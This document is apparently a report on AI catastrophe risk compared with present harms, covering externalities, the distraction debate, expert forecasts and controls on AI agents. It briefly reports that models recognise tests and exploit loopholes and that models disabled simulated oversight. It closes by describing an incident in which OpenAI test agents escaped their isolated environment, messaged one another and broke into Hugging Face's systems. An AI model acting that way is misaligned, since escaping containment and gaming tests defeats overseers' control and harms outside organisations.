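Suppose one kind of catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 10% chance of being permanent. It adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of permanent loss. Another kind has a 0.01% chance of happening and a 90% chance of being permanent if it does, which adds only 0.009 percentage points. So someone who cares mainly about extinction should still worry about disasters that humanity would probably survive.

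The permanence of an existential catastrophe matters so much because companies can learn from one another's data breaches, but there is only one human civilisation and so no earlier failure to learn from. Tests could partly replace that experience, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests and find loopholes in them. A good test result may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will behave in use.

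The argument is weaker if smaller disasters come first. An AI agent that escaped control for a week and did $1 billion of damage would teach people a great deal, and might frighten governments into acting. Safety researchers can't rule this out, but they can reasonably reply that a warning helps only if there is still enough time to act on it, and that the first serious failure might not be small.

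### Preparing before the evidence is complete

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may choose ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected. In its press release for the panel's report, the United Nations (2026) also warned that clear evidence might come only after the chance to use it had passed. The two groups aren't completely independent, since Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

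Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which deals with AI that could match people at most intellectual work, reaches a similar conclusion. For severe harms, it rejects "observe and mitigate", which means waiting for a problem to appear and then fixing it. It also concedes that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire. As a compromise, it proposes working now on the risks researchers can already foresee and leaving others until there is more evidence. This plan depends on safety research speeding up alongside AI itself, which competition might prevent.

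Preparation is needed partly because safety research takes time. Suppose researchers need five years to develop a reliable way of controlling a certain kind of system, and the system will arrive in three. Starting today would leave the world unprotected for two years, while waiting until the system exists would leave it unprotected for five.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that expert estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. It recommends that governments work out which responses they would need in many possible futures, instead of planning only for the most likely one. The British government already does something similar for other emergencies. It ranks national risks by likelihood and impact, much as companies do, but also tests whether it could respond to them.

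AI developers can take a comparable approach by making an "if-then commitment", a promise to take specific precautions if a model reaches a certain ability. A developer can prepare those precautions without predicting when a model might reach it. This demands less than stopping all work on AI until somebody proves it safe, and it's harder to dismiss because catastrophe is probably a long way off.

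### Costs that fall on everyone else

An externality is a cost of a company's action that falls on others, such as the harm from factory smoke. Suppose the global catastrophe in the earlier calculation would cost the world $10 trillion, based on a million deaths at $10 million each. A company worth $20 billion could lose at most $20 billion of that, or 0.2%. The other 99.8% would fall on other people, and the company's financial calculations would leave it out.

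In a catastrophe, shareholders who own a small part of every large company would lose much more than their stake in any one of them, and managers have lives and families to protect. Both groups might therefore want more caution than a single company's financial interests would justify. But managers usually have to defend spending by its effect on their own company.

Courts can make companies pay for some of the harm they cause others. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it does has a reason to prevent it. Bengio and colleagues note that harm from AI may be hard to trace to a particular design decision, and that the developer, the application builder, the deployer and the user may share responsibility for it.

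Even a perfect court couldn't collect $10 trillion from a company worth $20 billion. The company would go bankrupt, and limited liability means its shareholders would normally lose only their investment. Lawyers call a party that can't pay for the full harm "judgment-proof". Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a party tends to take too little care, because it can't lose more than its assets however much harm it causes.

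Whether this applies to real AI companies depends on the size of the harm. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) uses finances from mid-2025 to assess whether leading developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Trout concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but many of the start-ups plausibly couldn't. The leading start-ups have grown a great deal since then, so more of them could probably pay now. But even the largest companies had market values only in the low trillions of dollars, so every developer would be judgment-proof against a $10 trillion loss, and no court would exist to hold a developer liable after human extinction.

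Trout had earlier treated this as the industry's main distortion. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout noted that a company's solvency usually limits its liability in practice. By 2025 Trout thought competition and the economics of research might matter more, and admitted to being surprised. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. That is only a guess about two people, but it is plausible, because a chief executive who expects to win an enormous market may hardly think about bankruptcy.

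### Competition and free-riding

Suppose a developer spends $50 million on a method for detecting deception in AI models. If it publishes the method, competitors can use it for free. Even if it doesn't, its researchers may take much of what they know to a competitor, since California, where many of them work, doesn't enforce non-compete clauses. Each developer therefore has a reason to free ride by letting another pay for the research. A developer could try to keep its method secret, but then everyone else's models would stay as dangerous as before.

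The industry's reputation creates a similar problem. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged public trust in nuclear power generally, not just in the plant's owner. Trout expects a major AI accident to hurt the whole industry in the same way. A careless developer therefore bears only part of the damage from its own mistake, and careful competitors can suffer for it too.

Competition encourages some kinds of safety work. Developers have a strong commercial reason to reduce hallucinations, because customers notice them and a developer that eliminated them could win business from banks and hospitals that now hesitate to use AI. But customers can't easily tell whether a model's chance of contributing to a catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a million, so a developer gains few sales by reducing it. This may partly explain why deployers' priorities, which put inaccuracy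 and security near the top, also suit the companies that sell to them.

A cautious developer may lose money as well. If it spends three more months testing a model, a competitor may release one first and take its customers. In March 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, although its revenue the year before was $3.7 billion. Most of that value depended on future success, so falling behind could have cost OpenAI far more than a few months of sales. Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure between countries, which may hesitate to slow their own developers if they expect other countries not to slow theirs.

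Trout offers suggestive evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risk. He cites news reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous abilities. He also cites OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman AI, though this doesn't prove that the work stopped. In a survey he cites, 70% of machine learning researchers wanted society to give safety research more priority. Their opinion is informative, but it doesn't measure how much companies spend. Trout recommends compulsory insurance and works for a company that insures AI, though the company didn't fund the research.

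Competition hasn't stopped developers from taking precautions. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Several developers also added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The economic argument is only that developers will do less than would be best for society, and that pressure from competitors will make extra precautions hard to keep up.

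### The people at risk and the people in charge

Saeri and colleagues interpret the results of their survey of 272 experts as a case of moral hazard, in which someone takes more risk because others will bear much of the harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts typically rated vulnerability to AI risks at 4 to 5 for users and people affected by AI, 3 to 4 for developers, and 2 for suppliers of chips, data and cloud computing for most risks. They held developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for dealing with the risks.

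The people at risk from a technology often don't control it. Airline passengers can't inspect the engines and patients can't test their medicines, but compulsory standards, enforcement and liability give manufacturers in both industries reasons to protect them. Saeri and colleagues argue that AI has only early versions of these mechanisms, or none at all.

The survey measured opinions about vulnerability and responsibility, not how much care developers take, so it can't by itself show that moral hazard is affecting their behaviour. Developers were also rated moderately to highly vulnerable themselves (3 to 4). Still, the corporate disclosure study by Saeri and colleagues is consistent with moral hazard. Companies whose role made them most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it publicly.

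### What prevention is worth to society

If a $10 trillion catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, its expected cost to society is $10 billion a year. The table compares what a deployer and a frontier developer, each worth $20 billion, could do about this risk. All the numbers are again invented.

| | Deployer | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the chance the company can remove | One millionth | 1% |
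| Yearly value to the company | $20 | $200,000 |
| Yearly value to society | $10,000 | $100 million |

For both companies, the catastrophe would cost society 500 times the company's value, so preventing it is worth 500 times as much to society as to the company. Both would therefore neglect the risk, but the deployer's neglect costs society only $10,000 a year, less than the wages of one part-time employee.

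The developer's neglect is much more serious. Suppose a testing programme costs $10 million a year and removes 1% of the chance of catastrophe. That reduction is worth $100 million to society but only $200,000 to the developer. A manager who considered only the shareholders' money would reject the programme. Even the $500 billion developer in the earlier example would lose money on it, because it would gain only $5 million from the same reduction.

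The charge that companies have their priorities wrong is strong against frontier developers but weak against most deployers. A frontier developer that puts data protection first might give up a great deal that would help humanity, even if its shareholders did not object, while a regional bank that does the same gives up very little.

Saeri and colleagues also expect action by deployers and users to come too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. Yet the experts rated deployers' responsibility fairly high, even for misalignment. That rating combined whether a company ought to act, whether it has the skills to act, and how far it contributes to the harm. An expert could therefore rate a deployer highly because it ought to help, without thinking that it could help much.

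### What happens if the assumptions change

The 0.1% chance is a guess, and experts' estimates differ enormously. If the true chance were ten times smaller, the developer's work would be worth $10 million a year to society, and the $10 million programme would only break even. If it were ten times larger, the work would be worth $1 billion. The developer's contribution would still be 10,000 times as valuable as the deployer's in either case, because that ratio comes from how much influence each has over the risk. Those levels of influence are also guesses, but a large gap seems likely because the developer can change the model and the deployer can't.

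The size of the catastrophe matters more in judging deployers. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all eight billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, even if future generations count for nothing. If extinction had a 0.1% yearly chance, removing one millionth of that chance would be worth $80 million a year to society. A deployer that accepted those numbers couldn't excuse itself by saying its influence was tiny. It should probably still consider spending outside its own operations, since the same money might do much more if it funded independent safety research. People who distrust calculations that multiply very small probabilities by enormous losses will find this argument less persuasive than the others.

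Deployers might also have more influence together than separately. Suppose each of 100 deployers can demand a safety test from its AI provider at a cost of $1,000 in legal work, and each demand removes one millionth of the original 0.1% chance. A company that acts alone spends $1,000 and gets back $20. If all 100 act, each gets back $2,000, because it also benefits from the others' demands, and society gains $1 million. But each company would do even better by letting the other 99 pay, so the plan might fail without an organiser.

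Joint action could be more effective than this example suggests, because a developer can ignore one unhappy customer more easily than its 100 largest. Business customers already impose some conditions. According to Trout, a developer can hardly sell to large companies without general liability and cyber insurance. FS-ISAC has given banks a shared questionnaire for AI vendors, and adding a few questions about tests for dangerous abilities would take each bank very little effort, though it's less certain that the banks could judge the answers.

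The calculation also assumes that catastrophe starts with a developer's model, but it might come from many small failures at companies that use AI. Bengio and colleagues warn that a few models now support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one fault could affect all these fields at once. They also discuss a slower process in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own judgment gets worse and institutions can no longer oversee AI. They call the wider effects "highly speculative", and there is little evidence about how likely they are.

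If catastrophe did build up in this way, deployers would matter much more, because they largely decide where AI systems work and what those systems may do. Bengio and colleagues identify three features of a deployment that affect the danger: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can access, and which actions it is allowed to take. An electricity company that lets an AI agent operate part of the grid makes important decisions on all three, while a shop whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours does not. The argument that companies have misplaced their priorities is therefore weak against most deployers, but not against those that run critical infrastructure.

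### Whether governments should do it instead

A company might reply that preventing public catastrophes is a job for governments. A retailer isn't expected to defend the country, and it has arguably done its part if it pays its taxes and obeys the law. Governments can also solve the problem of competitive pressure, since a rule that binds every developer removes much of the advantage of being careless. Many of the experts in the Delphi study agreed that governments have great responsibility, and one thought they had even more than private companies.

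Governments don't have most of the knowledge about AI models or make most of the decisions about them. According to the United Nations panel, private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and they make many decisions about safeguards and release timing internally. Some laws require disclosure, but government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. The panel concluded that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It also found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up.

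Laws are slow as well. Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation typically takes years, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. Rules can also become outdated before they have much effect. Some require extra precautions for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions, which these thresholds don't measure.

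A retailer can reasonably argue that safety is the government's job, since it knows no more about the danger than a government does and can do little about it alone. The argument is much weaker for a frontier developer, which may be the only organisation that knows what its newest model can do. A developer could still fairly say that it can't be the only careful one, and ask for rules that also bind its competitors. But if it lobbied against such rules, it could hardly keep saying that safety was the government's job.

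## The case for putting present harms first, and the dispute over the odds of catastrophe

Many AI ethics scholars and civil-society groups would rather start with the people AI is already harming than with a disaster that hasn't happened. They often add that talk of extinction benefits the companies that build AI, because it draws attention away from what those companies do now.

### Whose data, and whose harm

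In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks while companies were already exploiting workers and taking other people's data on a massive scale. They also complained about synthetic media and the concentration of power.

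Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch made a similar case that year, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Kaltheuner wanted people to concentrate on known problems, such as biased outputs and the erosion of users' privacy. In November 2025, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said more bluntly that "AI is already killing us today", through unemployment and surveillance among other things, according to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025).

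These critics care about privacy, but their concerns differ from those of a bank's risk officer. If a bank protects its customers' records perfectly but uses them to turn down good borrowers from poor neighbourhoods, the critics would say the bank itself is doing the harm. A company can put data protection first and still do nearly everything these critics object to. In McKinsey's survey, fairness and worker displacement both ranked well below privacy.

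AI researchers have some sympathy with the critics' view of data. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers that 4,260 researchers gave in mid-2024. Only one in four thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. The use of data without consent was among the three potential harms they chose most often from a list, along with disinformation and cybercrime.

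The moral argument for putting present harms first is partly about certainty, since nobody has to estimate the probability of harms that have already happened. In January 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to pictures of a shoplifter. The argument is also about fairness, because the people who suffer such harms often have little say over the technology and gain little from it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends this to poorer countries, arguing that rich countries can fear extinction while being ignorant of suffering that already exists elsewhere. It mentions misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's language models.

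Safety researchers can answer that the victims of a future catastrophe are people too. If AI killed a million people in 2035, most of them would be people who are alive today. Someone who accepted a 5% chance of human extinction within a few decades would find it hard to rank biased lending above it, however unjust the lending was. Most of the critics don't accept anything like 5%. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (a different person from Margaret Mitchell) called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Much of the apparent moral disagreement is therefore about odds, although some critics would presumably still put a definite injustice ahead of a small chance of much greater harm.

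The critics and the safety researchers do agree that companies give too little weight to harm that falls on others, which includes the harm from a wrongly refused loan and most of the harm a catastrophe would cause.

### Whether talk of extinction helps AI companies

Swoboda and colleagues set out the charge of distraction as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

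The paper questions both premises. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than warnings of extinction. Some of the extra money could also pay for work on present harms. Executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but so did many academics with no AI company to promote. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and organised the letter calling for a pause. That is a reason to read the paper critically, but its point about ChatGPT seems right.

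Companies can also gain from playing down extinction risk. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that current problems with AI deserved people's full attention and was sceptical about speculative predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, contrasted doomsday scenarios with "immediate" and "tangible" risks. Talk of extinction could help sales by making a company's product sound powerful, but talk of ordinary problems could also help by making it sound manageable. Very few of the largest listed companies publicly acknowledge even misalignment, and more of them would probably talk about extinction if it were such good marketing.

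A company's motive for giving a warning also can't show whether the warning is true. The motive matters more for deciding who should write the rules. *Nature*'s editors complained in 2023 that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating that discussion, and a person could agree with them while thinking extinction quite likely. The editors also called narratives about extinction "fearmongering", in a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

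### Testing the distraction claim

If warnings of extinction distract people, those who read them should become less worried about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to select a convenient result afterwards.

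Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent. In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second, they rated how likely the harms were in the next ten years and how large the impact would be. In the third, they rated all three.

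Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't lower their ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, and in the first experiment it raised them by 0.18 points. People also thought immediate harms were considerably more likely than existential ones.

One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher. The published p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.40, which excludes a fall as large as the earlier one. But the third experiment had no British participants, and people rated every statement instead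 of just one, so the earlier result may not have been pure chance.

The experiments are fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or misinformation. They're much weaker evidence about priorities, because participants can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, while a legislator with limited time or a foundation with $10 million to give away has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the evidence, makes this point and concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, by a writer who takes existential risk seriously, goes too far in saying of distraction that "the claim simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously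 that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Later studies give some evidence about whom extinction warnings affect. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that concern about AI rises when messages are about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and that extinction messages haven't produced lasting public engagement. If extinction messages move few people, they can't distract many from present harms. Longer, more personal arguments may have more effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among newcomers to the subject, 60% raised their estimates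 and nobody lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. People who attend such an event aren't typical of the public, and the survey measured only views on existential risk, so it can't show whether anyone became less concerned about present harms.

None of these studies measured a company's budget. At most deployers, though, work on extinction risk can't be taking much money from work on fairness, because it receives hardly any. If anything is taking money from fairness there, it's much more likely to be cybersecurity, which far more organisations in McKinsey's survey were working on. Work on extinction risk could more plausibly displace work on fairness at a frontier developer or a government institute, where the same researchers could study either a model's bias or its ability to help build a weapon.

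### AI as a normal technology

Some sceptics of catastrophe rely less on present suffering than on how technologies usually spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet. Both transformed society, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI resembles a separate species or a superintelligence beyond human control. They offer "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it, though a reader can accept the description and still doubt the prediction.

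The prediction depends on the time between a new method and its effects. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide this time into stages. Researchers develop a language model, companies turn it into a product such as a code editor, early adopters build simple apps with it, and eventually people and organisations change how they work. Each stage can be slow, and a model's success on a test doesn't show that a product built on it is useful. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor gave the example of radiologists, who remain in demand although AI has long seemed likely to replace them.

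If AI spreads slowly, institutions have time to adapt. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends controls such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving a system only the permissions it needs. It argues for resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and failures, over policies that keep powerful models in a few hands, because those policies concentrate power and create single points of failure. Most of these measures would be familiar to a corporate security department, so the view fits deployers' existing habits much better than the safety researchers' view does. It also fits them better than the critics' view, since a well-controlled system can still treat people unfairly.

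Slow adoption gives less protection against some disasters than others. An AI that gradually took over a country's institutions would need people to adopt it widely. But a group would need only one model to design a pathogen, and a developer can run a dangerous system on its own computers before it sells anything. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that society can defend against a pathogen whoever designs it. That is true to a point, but the defences have to be ready.

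The prediction is hard to test, as their later comments show. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, interest in the essay rose. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, they called this "strange" and asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one product changed their minds. By the same reasoning, one impressive model shouldn't change many minds. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, argues that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. The dispute was still unresolved in May 2026, when Thompson (2026) treated it as the fundamental question about AI in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

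### What researchers and forecasters expect

O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports the "normal" view. When they asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only about 3% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by other misuse with 10% and misinformation with 9%. But privacy got only 4%, so the researchers' answers don't match companies' priorities either. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Alignment and control (4%), the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2%) and disempowerment (1%) were counted separately, and some answers about malicious use may have referred to catastrophic uses.

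A person's greatest worry is a poor guide to how likely they think other dangers are. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of those asked about particular dangers, 86% thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. The median estimate of the probability that advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. A researcher could easily give that estimate and still worry most about misinformation.

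The wording of the question affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked another randomly chosen group about the same outcome occurring because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, so the respondents evidently had no precise probabilities in mind, and a median of 5% shouldn't count as a measurement of the risk.

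O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the survey by Grace and colleagues for treating AI researchers as if they could predict the future, and point out that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitations didn't mention risk and that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median estimate of 5%. About 15% of the people invited to Grace's survey took part, compared with about 4% for the survey O'Donovan and colleagues analysed, which received 4,260 answers from almost 100,000 invitations. Neither sample is ideal, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that only activists put the odds of catastrophe at 5%.

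Experts may disagree partly because some know the arguments better than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety ideas were the least concerned. Learning more might make them worry more, or people who already worry might read more about the subject.

Specialist forecasting projects offer more recent figures with clearer definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates from May and June 2026 of the chance that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of some five-year period. That would be over 800 million people today, which is far more than a million deaths but short of extinction. Experts answered for a world where AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and for one where progress is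 rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table compares their answers with the older surveys.

| Who answered, and when | What they forecast | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% |
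| Experts, May to June 2026, slow progress | AI kills more than 10% of people | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| Experts, May to June 2026, rapid progress | AI kills more than 10% of people | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about 12 for 2030, though from a very low base, and by five for 2050 and 2100. Both sets of figures are conditional on the pace of progress, so estimating the overall risk also requires a probability of rapid progress. If that were one in four, the rapid scenario alone would contribute 0.25 percentage points to the risk by 2030 and 2.5 points by 2100.

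The medians also hide large disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%, which is an unusually wide gap even for forecasts about the distant future.

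### How the forecasters have done so far

Some of the shorter-term forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

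This is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' 0.38%, because forecasters themselves think faster progress means more danger. Anyone who expected slow progress in 2022 and has since seen rapid progress should probably have raised their estimate. But a forecaster can underestimate what AI will do without misjudging how well people will control it. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate over all 38 questions that had come due, including those on climate and weapons. The more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about long-term risks than the others.

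Newer forecasts may have the same weakness. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Yet the experts' median date for AI that beats most top professionals at nearly all non-physical work was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. They were forecasting when most of the panel would agree that such AI had arrived, which may be later than when it arrives.

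*Humanity in the Age of AI* argues that 60 years without AI that improves itself recursively or pursues hidden goals should make people think near-term catastrophe less likely. That reasoning is valid, but it should lower the estimate only slightly if such behaviour needs more capable systems than the earlier ones. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is on a dangerous path, and that such a path would have had a 30% chance of producing clear warning signs by now. Seeing none should lower the 10% estimate only to about 7%. The claim that there are no signs is also doubtful, since models have already disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests.

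### When a date becomes a budget

Companies and researchers often call catastrophe a "long-term" risk, but whether they are right depends on how large a catastrophe they mean. The Delphi experts saw a substantial chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, but $100 billion in losses was enough to count. The newer forecasts considered the death of a tenth of humanity and put most of that risk after 2030. Even with rapid progress, the experts put the chance at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100.

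The date matters to a company because companies discount future losses. A company that expects a 10% return on its investments treats a loss of $110 next year as equal to a loss of $100 today. In general, at a discount rate *r*, a loss in *t* years is worth the loss divided by (1 + *r*) to the power *t*. Suppose two managers at a $20 billion company agree that AI has a 1% chance of destroying the company's entire value, an expected loss of $200 million, and disagree only about when. The table gives that expected loss in 2026 money. The lower rate is closer to what a government might use.

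| Year of the possible loss | Value in 2026 at 10% a year | Value in 2026 at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $137 million | $185 million |
| 2050 | $20 million | $124 million |
| 2100 | $0.2 million | $46 million |

At the company's discount rate, moving the date of a catastrophe from 2030 to 2050 removes 85% of the expected loss, so the managers could propose completely different budgets even if they disagreed only about the date. At a 2% rate, the same change removes only a third. A company can reasonably discount money, but many philosophers would object to discounting deaths merely because they happen later, since a death in 2050 is as bad for the person who dies as one in 2030.

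Planning cycles can reduce the weight of future losses more than discounting does. A three-year plan gives no weight to a loss in the fourth year. A manager whose bonus and budget depend on this year's results has little reason to prepare for 2035, even if the preparation would take nine years.

Disagreement about the speed of AI progress can affect even a three-year plan. If the experts' estimated risk up to 2030 is spread evenly over four years, the chance of losing a tenth of humanity during a three-year plan is 0.06% under slow progress and 0.75% under rapid progress. For the $20 billion company, the expected loss is $12 million or $150 million. A deployer that can remove only a millionth of the risk should spend $12 or $150, so its managers don't need to resolve the disagreement. A developer of the same size that can remove 1% should spend $120,000 or $1.5 million, a difference that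 could determine whether it hires several more safety researchers. Counting the losses to everyone else would make the difference far larger.

Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that recommends allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. That rule doesn't settle how many years ahead a company should look.

AI may cause serious harm well within an ordinary planning period. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031, which implies roughly a 16% chance within five years. Forecasters most often expected it to start with AI errors in critical infrastructure or with a cyberattack, and most large companies already have security teams to deal with cyberattacks.

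## Whether the same safeguards serve both kinds of risk

If serious harm from AI starts with a cyberattack, a company that secures its systems against data thieves also does a little to prevent a catastrophe, so it matters less that the company puts data protection first. This argument is only partly right, and it applies much more to companies that use AI than to companies that build it. Data protection and catastrophe prevention conflict over whether to keep records of prompts. Providers say that some of the most dangerous misuse shows up only in a record of many prompts, and many business customers don't want their provider to keep one.

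### Controlling agents at work

An AI agent takes actions, such as editing files or preparing payments, instead of only answering questions. In KPMG's survey for the first quarter of 2026, more than half of organisations were deploying agents and another 30% were testing them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A chatbot that misreads an invoice produces a wrong sentence, but an agent may pay the wrong amount. The 62% of respondents who told Stanford HAI and McKinsey that security and risk stood in the way of using agents at full scale probably had such mistakes in mind as well as hackers. (Respondents could name several obstacles, and on average they named about three, so the 62% didn't necessarily consider it the main one.)

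Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to process suppliers' invoices. The bank can let the agent read invoices and prepare payments but not open customers' loan files or change a supplier's account number. An intruder who takes over the agent then has less to steal, and an agent that pursues its task in a way nobody intended has fewer ways to do damage. The bank doesn't need to know in advance which problem it will have.

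The bank can also log what the agent reads and does. After a leak, investigators can use the log to work out whose data was taken. The same log can show that the agent has started probing systems unrelated to invoices, but this helps only if a person or a monitoring program checks it in time to stop the agent.

Human approval is harder to apply widely. Nearly 60% of businesses in KPMG's survey planned to have employees validate each of their agents' outputs, which is realistic for 50 payments a day. If an agent took 10,000 actions a day and each check took 30 seconds, the bank would need about ten people who did nothing else, and they would probably start approving actions without reading them. Requiring approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to undo makes more sense. In the same survey, 43% of businesses had identified high-risk uses where they would not let agents act autonomously.

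Finally, the bank needs an incident response plan that specifies who may switch off the agent, cancel its passwords and notify customers. The bank would want such a plan for a data breach anyway.

A bank has its own good reasons to pay for these controls, so any contribution they make to preventing a catastrophe costs society nothing extra. That contribution is tiny at most banks, though it could be substantial at companies that run critical infrastructure. But only 43% of businesses in KPMG's survey were building security controls into their agents.

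### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The incident was both a security breach at Hugging Face and a failure by OpenAI to contain its own AI.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several models could attack software. OpenAI had given the models fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they exploited flaws in a software service that the test machines shared, and used it to reach the internet and leave one another messages. They then looked for solutions to their test problems on other companies' systems. At Hugging Face they obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for further systems.

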